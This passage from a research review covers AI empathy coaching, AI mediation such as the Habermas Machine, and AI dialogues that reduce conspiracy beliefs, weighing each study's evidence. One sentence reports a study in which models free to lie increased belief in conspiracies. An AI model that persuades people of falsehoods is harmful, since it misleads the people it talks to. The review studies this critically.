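The scores picked up a large effect of coaching, so the lack of correlation can't be because they are mostly noise. A harder objection to answer is that the sufferer was a computer program, and people who feel a great deal for their friends may feel little for a program. Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) found, in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, that 69% of clinicians and students who practised on AI patients reported genuine empathy, but only 47% disagreed that real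 empathy was hard to feel for an AI patient. Warm-hearted people might do better with a real friend in trouble than they did with the program.

The finding is still useful to anyone designing a coach. Lend an Ear suggests that many people who write poor replies already care, and that some of them need only a few better habits, so a coach wouldn't have to make them care more. The finding also means that a coach can't teach only the users who rate themselves low on empathy.

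The 150 untrained people who checked GPT-4o's scoring produced a similar ranking through their choices (a rank correlation of 0.75). No single behaviour among the six predicted their choices, so they seem to have responded to the conversation as a whole. But they were bystanders, and Lend an Ear measured no outcomes in real people in distress. It also measured nothing after the day of the session, which took about 20 minutes. The researchers add that their scenarios resemble support between colleagues or strangers. A textbook phrase such as "it sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed" may be received less well from a spouse than from a colleague.

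### What the recipient makes of it

Suppose an AI helps Ruth phrase her apology to Dana well. Does Dana feel better than she would have after a clumsier apology Ruth wrote alone? No experiment has tested exactly this, but several have tested the effect of a message's wording separately from the effect of people's beliefs about where it came from.

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), AI-generated messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written messages did. But recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI, according to USC, the researchers' university. The two effects were similar in size. People felt equally heard by AI and human messages when both were accurately labelled, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

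*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants in total. People rated the same AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because a program can work out why losing a job is frightening, but "my heart aches for you" means little from something that doesn't feel.

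These experiments compare a human author with an AI author, but Ruth's apology has both. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment that included this combination. About 350 people saw each of three labels on medical advice: "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They rated the "human + AI" advice as less empathic than the "human" advice (*d* = 0.26), and no more empathic than the "AI" advice. An apology from a friend is different from medical advice, so Dana might give Ruth more credit for her effort than these people gave the doctor, or she might mind the AI's help much more.

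Ruth could choose not to mention the AI, but Dana may still wonder whether she used it. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected AI help in a message labelled as human rated it as less empathic and supportive. This is a correlation, and people may have become suspicious because the message struck them as cold. But if suspicion does lower the ratings, it can also harm people who wrote every word themselves, since readers are unreliable at telling AI text from human text. The 15 people whom Kim and colleagues interviewed predicted that this would happen in online support groups. They thought that once everyone had access to a writing assistant, members would start to doubt even replies written without it. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". They did not observe it, but it would harm people who never chose to use the tool. A trial like HAILEY's can't detect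 this harm because it measures one reply at a time.

*Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, reports early evidence that AI suggestions help people respond faster and more clearly. A quick, clear reply may make the sender seem attentive, but if the reader decides that an AI wrote it, the sender may seem to have made little effort.

People don't always prefer a human, though. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 participants, on support after minor unpleasantness such as a rude remark. People who received support from an AI, or believed they did, were less afraid of being judged than people with a human supporter, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from an AI and were pleasantly surprised. The researchers measured all this by self-report immediately afterwards, and the human supporters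 were strangers or co-workers, not friends.

These results are compatible with the label effect, because feeling heard is different from feeling safe from judgement. But they offer little reassurance to someone who uses an AI as an editor. When Dana reads Ruth's apology, she doubts who wrote the words but doesn't get the safety of confiding in a machine, because Ruth is still a person with opinions about her.

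When people can choose, they also tend to choose empathy from a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this preference, and Rubin and colleagues found it in people who were looking for emotional engagement. People partly want a sympathetic message to show that someone made an effort, so an assistant that reduces the writer's effort also weakens that evidence.

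### Help while the AI is on, and skill that remains

An assistant like HAILEY helps only with the message being written, unless the writer also learns from it. A supporter who sees "Don't worry!" replaced often enough may stop writing it. But the help could also hinder learning. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which suggestions during a task distracted learners and made them dependent, so that some did worse once the help was gone. To find out which happens, researchers have to test people again without the AI. Lend an Ear did this over a span of minutes, with participants writing their second and third conversations unaided. Several other recent studies of coaching have done something similar.

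Louie and colleagues recruited 94 people with some background in psychology, social work or a related subject but less than a year's counselling experience. Each participant had a ten-minute text conversation with an AI patient, practised with a second patient for twenty minutes and was then tested with a third. During the practice, half of them could read AI feedback on their replies, including alternative wordings and the reasons for them. Nobody had feedback during the test.

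The group that received feedback did better on empathy than the group that practised without it (*d* = 0.72), mainly because the group without feedback got worse. Its share of replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points, while the feedback group's share rose by 5.4 points, which was not a significant change. The feedback group also asked more good questions and reflected more of what the patient had said, but its advantage over the other group on these skills was not significant.

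Louie and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the decline. They designed the AI patients to resist suggestions, and both groups gave fewer bad ones by the end. But the patients reacted in much the same way whether or not a reply was empathic, so people without feedback had no reason to keep making the effort. Tiredness may also have contributed, since expressed empathy dropped during the HAILEY trial too. The study had no group without AI, so it can't separate these causes. People who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening skills while their empathy declined. Practising on a simulated friend without feedback could therefore make people worse at comforting others and more confident that they are good at it.

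The test closest to a conversation with a real patient used actors. In *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested 51 clinicians and students before and after training. Each time, participants discussed cancer with an actor who played the patient. Between the tests, 26 practised with SOPHIE, an animated AI patient that also gave feedback, and 25 read material on the same skills. The actor and four other people rated each conversation. Those four didn't know which training each participant had received or which conversation came first.

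Scores for empathy rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the SOPHIE group and by 0.07 in the reading group, a difference of *d* = 0.59. But the SOPHIE group started lower, at 0.51 against 0.58, and both groups finished at 0.65. People who happen to score low on a first test tend to score higher on a second one anyway, so part of the larger gain may have nothing to do with SOPHIE. Adjusting the final scores for the starting scores would probably put SOPHIE's advantage between zero and 0.07. The reported *p* for empathy is 0.002, but with 51 people a *d* of 0.59 gives a *p* of about 0.04. The trial provides real evidence that practice with an AI can carry over to a conversation with a person, but the evidence for empathy is weaker than you would think from the headline numbers.

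A newer version of SOPHIE covers 24 medical situations and needs no human staff. Hasan and colleagues had 59 people complete two conversations with it, and the participants' empathy scores rose by 0.11 from the first to the second. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers say familiarity with the system could explain the rise.

| Study | Who received the words in the final test | Result for expressed empathy | Later follow-up |
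|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues (HAILEY) | Nobody; replies to old posts, with the AI still on | Up 19.6% | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o in the role of a sufferer | Up 0.98 SD on six behaviours combined | None |
| Louie and colleagues | An AI patient | *d* = 0.72, mostly from a decline without feedback | None |
| Haut and colleagues | An actor | *d* = 0.59, with unequal starting scores | None |

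Coaching can improve what people write or say without help shortly afterwards, but nobody has shown that the improvement lasts a month or that a grieving friend would notice it. The figures in the table don't show that coaching works better than live rewriting, because the studies used different scales. The two look closer when measured by human preference. Judges would choose a reply written with HAILEY over an unaided one about 55% of the time, and the statistical model from Lend an Ear puts the equivalent average for coaching at about 58%. A fair comparison would randomly assign people from the same group to live suggestions, coaching or neither, and have all of them write without AI a month later to people who really need support.

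Until someone runs that trial, the choice depends mostly on the situation. A person who writes two condolence letters a year has little reason to train for them, and may forget the training between letters. A volunteer who answers distressed strangers every night could use either training or suggestions. A doctor at a bedside can't stop to click on a suggestion, so they need to have learned the skill beforehand.

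AI can also support people's thinking but leave the wording to them. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared this approach with AI that wrote along with people, using a task about gratitude. Supporting their thinking better preserved people's sense that the writing was their own, although they didn't always notice that they were getting help. HAILEY could do this by pointing out that "Don't worry!" might sound dismissive and letting the supporter find something better. That would be slower, and supporters who are stuck for words might give up. But it would give them practice, and they would be less likely to claim experiences that weren't theirs.

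Coaching has a further advantage if recipients care who chose the words. When Dana asks whether Ruth wrote the apology herself, Ruth can truthfully say yes. Dana might still mind that Ruth had rehearsed it with a chatbot, but the experiments on labels haven't tested for that reaction.

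## Mediating between people who disagree

An AI can mediate between people who disagree by suggesting gentler wording during a live conversation. It can also keep them apart, ask each of them privately what they think, and draft a statement they might all accept. The best-known experiments on these two approaches date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now long out of date. Newer studies have begun to look at what people do after an AI has mediated their disagreement.

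### Rephrasing messages in an argument about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022. They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict, and each pair argued by text message. In randomly selected pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

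On every other turn, the assistant held back the user's message and offered three alternatives. Suppose the partner writes, "Criminals ignore the law, so new rules only hurt people like me," and the user types, "That's nonsense, background checks save lives." The three kinds of rephrasing might look like this:

| Kind | What it does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Repeats the partner's point, to show that the user took it in | "So you feel new rules would only burden people who already obey them. I still think background checks save lives." |
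| Validation | Grants that the partner may reasonably think differently, without agreeing | "It makes sense that you'd worry about that. My own view is that background checks save lives." |
| Politeness | Makes the same point more courteously | "I see it differently, because I think background checks save lives." |

The user could send any of these, edit one or keep the original. Users accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time. The accepted messages contained more acknowledgement, agreement and hedging than the originals, but covered the same topics.

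Unlike the HAILEY researchers, Argyle and colleagues surveyed the people who received the messages. Five questions measured the quality of the conversation, including whether people felt their partner had heard and understood them. Four more measured "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to respect political opponents in general and let them argue their case.

Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. Unsurprisingly, the users didn't rate the conversation any better, since their partners received no suggestions. But their reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their partners' did. Neither side changed its views on gun policy more than people in unassisted chats did. The researchers had hoped for this because they wanted to improve the argument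 without favouring a side.

Among pairs who talked long enough for all four planned suggestions, the partners' gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. Only 44% of participants were in such chats. The researchers compared them with people in unassisted chats of the same length. This is fair if the suggestions didn't affect how long people stayed, which seems reasonable because almost identical shares stayed to the end with and without the assistant. But people who stay in an argument may also respond more to politeness, so the larger effect doesn't show that four suggestions work better than one.

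Nearly three months later, Argyle and colleagues contacted the participants again and found no evidence that the effects had lasted.

The partners felt understood partly because of sentences that GPT-3 had written. Someone who restates your point accurately has normally listened to it, but here the user could click on a restatement without thinking about it. The experiment shows that an AI can make people feel that an opponent understands them, but not that the opponent does. The reciprocity questions don't show whether the opponent understands either. One of them asked whether it is important to imagine how things look to people on the other side, and a person can agree with that without managing to do it.

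### How the Habermas Machine drafts a joint statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that keeps people apart, like a human mediator who goes back and forth between people in separate rooms. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will come to agree if they reason together under ideal conditions.

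About five people each spend five minutes privately writing an opinion on the same question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate "group statements", each meant to express what the group has in common. A smaller model, called the reward model, then uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16 statements.

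The researchers trained the reward model on rankings from earlier participants. For each person, it gives every statement a score *r*. The difference between two scores determines how likely the person is to prefer statement 1 to statement 2:

*P*(prefers 1 to 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance. Sorting a person's scores gives their predicted ranking, and a voting rule combines everyone's rankings to choose a winner.

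Suppose three people are discussing whether their town should close its high street to cars, and the machine has written only three statements. It predicts these rankings:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close it all week | Close it on Saturdays | Leave it open |
| Ben | Leave it open | Close it on Saturdays | Close it all week |
| Carla | Close it on Saturdays | Close it all week | Leave it open |

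Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The machine instead compares the statements two at a time. Ben and Carla prefer closing the street on Saturdays to closing it all week, and Ana and Carla prefer it to leaving the street open. The Saturday statement wins both comparisons 2–1, so the machine selects it.

With more people and statements, the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The machine handles this with the Schulze method, which compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model may write the same compromise several times.

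Now suppose Carla agrees with Ana and ranks "all week" first, Saturdays second and "leave it open" last. "All week" now wins both of its contests 2–1, even though it is Ben's last choice and nobody ranks the Saturday compromise last. The rule selects the option the majority prefers, which isn't necessarily common ground.

Ben gets another chance at the next stage. In the experiments, the machine ran its simulated election several times, and participants ranked the winning statements themselves. They then privately critiqued the group's favourite. Ben might point out that his shop gets its deliveries on weekday mornings. The machine used the critiques to write and select new statements. Participants ranked those, then chose between the best original statement and the best revised one. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

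The critiques did help minorities. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and an analysis of the text gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These are averages, so they don't guarantee Ben anything. Designers who want a guarantee could change the voting rule. Researchers tried several rules in an earlier version of the system, including one based only on the most dissatisfied participant.

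### What happened in the experiments

The researchers ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, they put 439 people into 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a *d* of about 0.2. The machine's statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

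In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. A further experiment, with 245 people, suggests that this wasn't only because they had worked on it. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements, and participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

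The researchers also measured whether people changed their own positions. Their index of group agreement is the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of the question, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The index rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

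People might have converged because they learned what the others thought. To check, the researchers had 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement didn't change. The comparison is imperfect because these people also wrote no critiques. But the groups with human mediators wrote no critiques either, and they converged to a similar extent in the rounds where the human's statement won. That finding was exploratory, but it suggests that having a good joint statement matters more than whether an AI wrote it.

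Finally, Tessler and colleagues held a citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of the public discusses policy. Two hundred people met online for an hour a week over three weeks and considered nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Average views on Brexit did not change measurably.

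When separate groups all move the same way, the AI may have influenced them. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards "agree" when their statements leaned that way. The relationship was positive but not significant (*p* = 0.15), so a modest influence remains possible. The assembly also had no comparison group, and no experts gave evidence as they would at a real assembly.

### Agreement without understanding

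If Ruth and Dana submitted their quarrel to the Habermas Machine, each would privately write her side, and the machine might produce a statement like "We value our friendship, and we believe friends should be open about their plans." Both could endorse it while Ruth still had no idea why the photographs hurt.

Ruth and Dana can agree on a text, and may feel represented if each finds her own concern in it, without understanding each other. To test understanding, researchers could ask Ruth to write down Dana's complaint and then ask Dana whether Ruth got it right. Neither Argyle and colleagues nor Tessler and colleagues did this.

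The Habermas Machine experiments provide good evidence of agreement and some evidence that people felt represented. In two-thirds of discussions in the first experiment, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. The evidence of understanding is much weaker. Participants often reported that they had learned about other viewpoints, but the researchers did not check what they had learned or measure whether they felt warmer towards the people who held those views. In the gun experiment, by contrast, people felt better understood by their opponents but agreed with them no more than before.

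Critics object to treating agreement as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that the Habermas Machine conflicts with Habermas's own views. On Volpe's reading, Habermas thought people need some shared understanding before they can argue properly, but did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's training target, data and voting rule each reflect a view of what discussion is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic discussion.

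Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who developed the machine, acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely missing when people never interact. They see advantages in privacy, because people may be more honest when nobody is watching and the mediator won't judge them. They also think the importance of empathy depends on the purpose, since people may need it to end a conflict but perhaps not to agree on the wording of a document. They leave open whether a policy survives in practice if its supporters don't trust each other.

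In reply to criticism about consensus, Tessler and colleagues argue that "common ground" needn't mean that everyone thinks the same. It can be whatever people will accept as given for the sake of discussion, and a group statement could include both what the group agrees on and what it disagrees on. This is a good answer to the claim that such a tool must smooth over disagreement, but a weaker defence of the system they tested, which was trained to produce statements that people would endorse, not statements that were clear about where people differed. The developers themselves warn that in very large groups the same goal could produce short, bland statements with little content.

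The objections matter more for neighbours who have stopped speaking than for a residents' association that needs a short statement about parking within days. The neighbours might do better with a mediator that used the private stage to prepare them to talk to each other. The developers similarly suggest that an AI could first help each participant work out and express their own position.

### Whom people choose to talk to next

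In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) went beyond ratings and observed whom people chose to talk with. Participants discussed a divisive political topic in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay, join another group or start a new one. Without intervention, people in this situation may drift towards those who agree with them.

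The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to one of three conditions. In the first, participants had no AI. In the second, GPT-4o suggested messages that firmly promoted the participant's own opinion. In the third, the "relational" condition, GPT-4o also took account of the other members' opinions and suggested messages that acknowledged their points and looked for common ground.

The researchers measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which runs from −1 to 1. This correlation fell by 0.135 in the relational condition and stayed level or rose slightly without AI, a significant difference in trend. About a third of participants changed groups after each round in every condition, so relational suggestions affected which groups people ended up in but didn't make them more likely to stay in their group. The groups became more mixed even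 though only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stated opinion.

Suggestions that promoted only the user's view had no significant effect on this correlation, but they moved the average opinions of different groups further apart than they moved without AI. Other writing assistants designed to serve only their users could have the same effect, though this prompt was more combative than most because it told the model to reinforce the user's stance even if it was divisive.

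In the relational condition, AI wrote 37% of the messages, and users sent nearly all of these unedited. The messages these users wrote themselves were also more positive than those of people without AI. The users may have picked up the tone from the suggestions, or they may just have been answering friendlier messages. The AI was on throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep writing more positively without it.

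Huq and colleagues later tested whether people needed the AI. They showed 154 new participants a standing instruction to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and be cooperative. The instruction had no detectable effect on segregation. This suggests people need help with the wording, not just good advice. However, the researchers ran this test about nine months after the main experiment and didn't randomly assign people between the two.

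### AI that runs the discussion

Other systems leave the wording to the participants and manage the discussion. In *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, people in six countries discussed policy on antibiotic resistance in video groups of eight to ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and intervened when people were uncivil. This format at least lets people meet each other. But the researchers compared those who took part with a control group, so the comparison tests the whole ten-hour event, not the software's contribution.

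Experiments that isolate the facilitator's effect have mostly measured decision quality. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to identify the best of several candidates. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without one. But a group can decide better because someone mentions a crucial fact, even if its members don't like each other any more than before. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) asked people whether they would rather repeat a task with the same group or a random one. Between 77% and 80% chose the same group, with no significant difference between groups that had an AI facilitator, a human facilitator, a written message or no facilitation.

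The largest field example is Sway, a chat platform that pairs students who disagree about a topic. An AI called Guide joins their chat to ask challenging questions, calm things down and suggest more constructive wording. Heterodox Academy's *Sway* (2026) reports that more than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions have used the platform. According to the platform's own figures, 93% of students felt their partner respected them, and 56% of those who started with the most extreme view on a topic finished with a more moderate one.

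That second figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group. As with the low first scores in the SOPHIE trial, some extreme answers would have moved towards the middle anyway. A conversation with a fellow student might have had the same effect without Guide. A student can also become more moderate without understanding the other side, for example out of embarrassment.

| Study | Do opponents talk to each other? | Evidence about understanding | Observed behaviour towards others | Later follow-up |
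|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | Yes, in pairs | Whether people felt understood | None beyond the chat | No lasting effect found at nearly three months |
| Tessler and colleagues (2024) | No | Whether people said they had learned about other views | None | None reported |
| Huq and colleagues | Yes, in groups | None | Which group people joined next | None reported |
| Heterodox Academy (Sway) | Yes, in pairs | Reports to instructors on how well students grasped each other's reasoning | None beyond the chat | None reported |

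Sway would suit the missing experiment because it already matches students who disagree and collects their opinions before and after they talk. Its developers could switch Guide off for a random half of the pairs, then ask each student to explain their partner's position and have the partner mark the explanation. A term later, they could offer the same students another conversation with someone they disagree with, without an AI, and record who accepts.

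## Talking a person out of a conspiracy belief

A mediator shouldn't take sides, but someone who thinks that Jewish families secretly run the world needs to find out that this is false. In a debunking dialogue, an AI uses evidence to answer a person's own reasons for a false belief. Researchers have shown many times that these dialogues weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. They know much less about whether the dialogues change how believers treat other people.

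### How a debunking dialogue works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, introduced the procedure that most later studies have copied. American adults went through it online, for pay:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing, then the evidence or experiences that led them to it.
2. A language model condenses this into a single sentence.
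3. The participant rates their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).
4. A model that has the participant's reasons and rating argues against the theory. The two exchange three rounds of messages, which takes about eight minutes.
5. The participant rates the same sentence again.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words. Four in ten participants, chosen at random, instead talked to it about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs are better.

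Suppose Owen thinks the moon landings were filmed in a studio, because the flag seems to wave and there is no wind on the moon. An article about Apollo might never mention the flag, but the model can explain that a rod along the top edge held it out, and that the cloth kept swinging after the astronauts let go because there was no air to slow it. Owen's belief rating drops from 80 to 64, a loss of 16 points or 20% of his original rating, but he still thinks the landings were probably faked. If everyone who had the dialogue changed as much as Owen, and the comparison group dropped by 1 point, the effect would be 15 points.

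### The 2024 experiments

In the results as originally published, belief fell by an average of 21% after the dialogue in the first experiment and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% in the comparison groups. The dialogue reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. These averages measure how much belief weakened, not how many people gave up the theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had the dialogue ended below 50 points, against 2% of the comparison group.

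The article reports effect sizes of *d* = 1.15 and 0.79, which are very large by the usual standards. This is partly because only people who started at 50 or above took part, so their starting scores were close together and the standard deviation was small. In a later experiment by the same researchers, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points. That is an effect size of 0.70 when divided by the standard deviation before the conversation, but 0.54 when divided by the average of the standard deviations before and after. Points are a safer way to compare these studies, and it would be a mistake to judge a *d* of 1.15 against the smaller ones from studies of coaching or mediation.

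The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief had barely moved since the end of the conversation. About a third of participants, in roughly equal proportions from both groups, missed the two-month follow-up. When the researchers assumed that these people had gone back to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. Few effects of a short conversation last this well. For example, the gains from rephrased messages in the gun-policy chats had apparently disappeared within three months.

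Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell after the dialogue. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 popular theories before and after the conversation, and the researchers left out any that matched the one under discussion. The average rating fell by 3.1 points after the dialogue and rose by 1.6 points after the unrelated chat. Two months later, the dialogue group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

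In the second experiment, the dialogue increased people's intention to unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory (β = 0.39) and to ignore or argue with people who believe it (β = 0.42). The second change isn't obviously kind, because Owen's score would rise whether he patiently explained the flag to his brother or stopped speaking to him. Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory were already low and didn't fall significantly.

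The researchers also tried to measure behaviour by asking people to sign a petition against the theory they had believed. They had to drop this measure because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the petitions, and people who checked them judged that only about half opposed the theory. Someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, for example, got a petition for more openness about aliens.

### The expression of concern and the correction

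In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the editors investigate. Phelan reported that, besides the inconsistent screening rules described earlier, an error in the code that merged the data had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. As a result, others had trouble reproducing some of the article's numbers.

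Costello and colleagues released their correction package on 29 September 2026. It reduces the screened participants from 774 to 748 in the first experiment and from 1,553 to 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The package also limits the analysis of protest intentions to the wave of the second experiment in which the question was clearly worded. The summary still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, and the researchers told *Science* that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* does not appear to have published a correction as of early December 2026, so the exact effects given above, which come from the original article, are provisional.

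The main finding probably holds. The screening rules mostly concerned what people did before the conversation, such as failing an attention check or rating their belief below 50. Applying these rules inconsistently changes whom the results describe but is unlikely to create a 12-point difference between randomly assigned groups. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The original team has also found effects of similar size in new samples.

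### Is it the evidence?

The dialogue could work because the model presents evidence, or because it is polite, seems neutral, writes a great deal or answers objections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature at a time. They randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the dialogue.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
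|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Participants treat the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The sentence they rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| They rate their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

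Only the last version of the dialogue was clearly worse than the standard one. An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect without counterevidence, whereas the current paper reports a small fall in belief. This experiment had no group that talked about something else, so some of that fall might have happened anyway.

The other differences in the table are too small to interpret. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. The experiment therefore shows that the dialogue still works without any one of these features, but each feature may still make some difference.

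In the version without evidence, the AI told more stories and more often asked people to think about how their belief affected others. These appeals to empathy were a poor substitute for facts. They might still help alongside facts, but this comparison can't show that. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing it, with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Some had a dialogue tailored to their information and others had one tailored to their values. In both, the AI checked their claims against the facts. Both dialogues worked about equally well, and better than simply stating that the claim was wrong.

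A second experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 903 people, tested whether a conversation is necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%. One good answer to a person's own reasons for the belief may achieve most of what a dialogue does. The single message also has a practical advantage, because fewer people quit during it than during the dialogue (0.8% against 5.1%).

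### When people think the AI is human

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), all 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but some were told it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that people are persuaded by an AI because they think a machine has no agenda. Belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5 points.

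In comments at the end, 21% of the "expert" group suspected they had talked to an AI, 45% clearly referred to a human and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Drop-out was high, at 47.5% in the expert group and 42.7% in the AI group, but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues got a different result for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers suggest that people are warier of AI when the subject is their health, or have become warier of it in general.

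The study's exclusions could also explain the result. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, a rule that could only remove people from the group with the human label. People who are hard to fool may also be hard to persuade, so removing them may have made that group look more persuadable than it was. The excluded people resembled the others in starting belief, age and education, but suspiciousness is harder to check.

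Neither study supports the idea that the dialogue works because people defer to machines. In data pooled from three experiments, *Just the Facts* found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but people with fairly low trust still changed by about 11 points. A well-informed friend might do as well with the same evidence, but few friends have it ready, and none of these experiments tested a human persuader.

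If evidence is mainly what persuades people, the method should favour the truth, but only when the model is truthful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models free to lie could also increase belief in conspiracies.

### Theories about events still unfolding

An AI has less evidence to offer in the days after a shooting, when little is known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the dialogue about a week after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 believers), and again about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 believers). A quarter of participants read a list of 15 checked facts about the attack, and another quarter debated cats and dogs with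 the AI.

In the Trump experiment, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the pet debate and 5.6 points more than the list of facts. In the Kirk experiment, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. These effects are roughly half the size of those for older theories. Because so little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI argued less from facts and more often about what counts as evidence, pointing out that missing information isn't a sign of a plot.

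A model can also be out of date about recent events. In 34 conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told participants that Kirk had not been killed. Seven of these participants were believers included in the analysis, and excluding them barely changed the immediate results. But an AI that denies a widely reported killing could easily give someone a new reason to suspect a cover-up.

Drop-out was a bigger problem in the Trump experiment. Thirty-two people left during the debunking dialogue, three during the pet debate and none while reading the facts. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, the dialogue's advantage over the list of facts is no longer certain.

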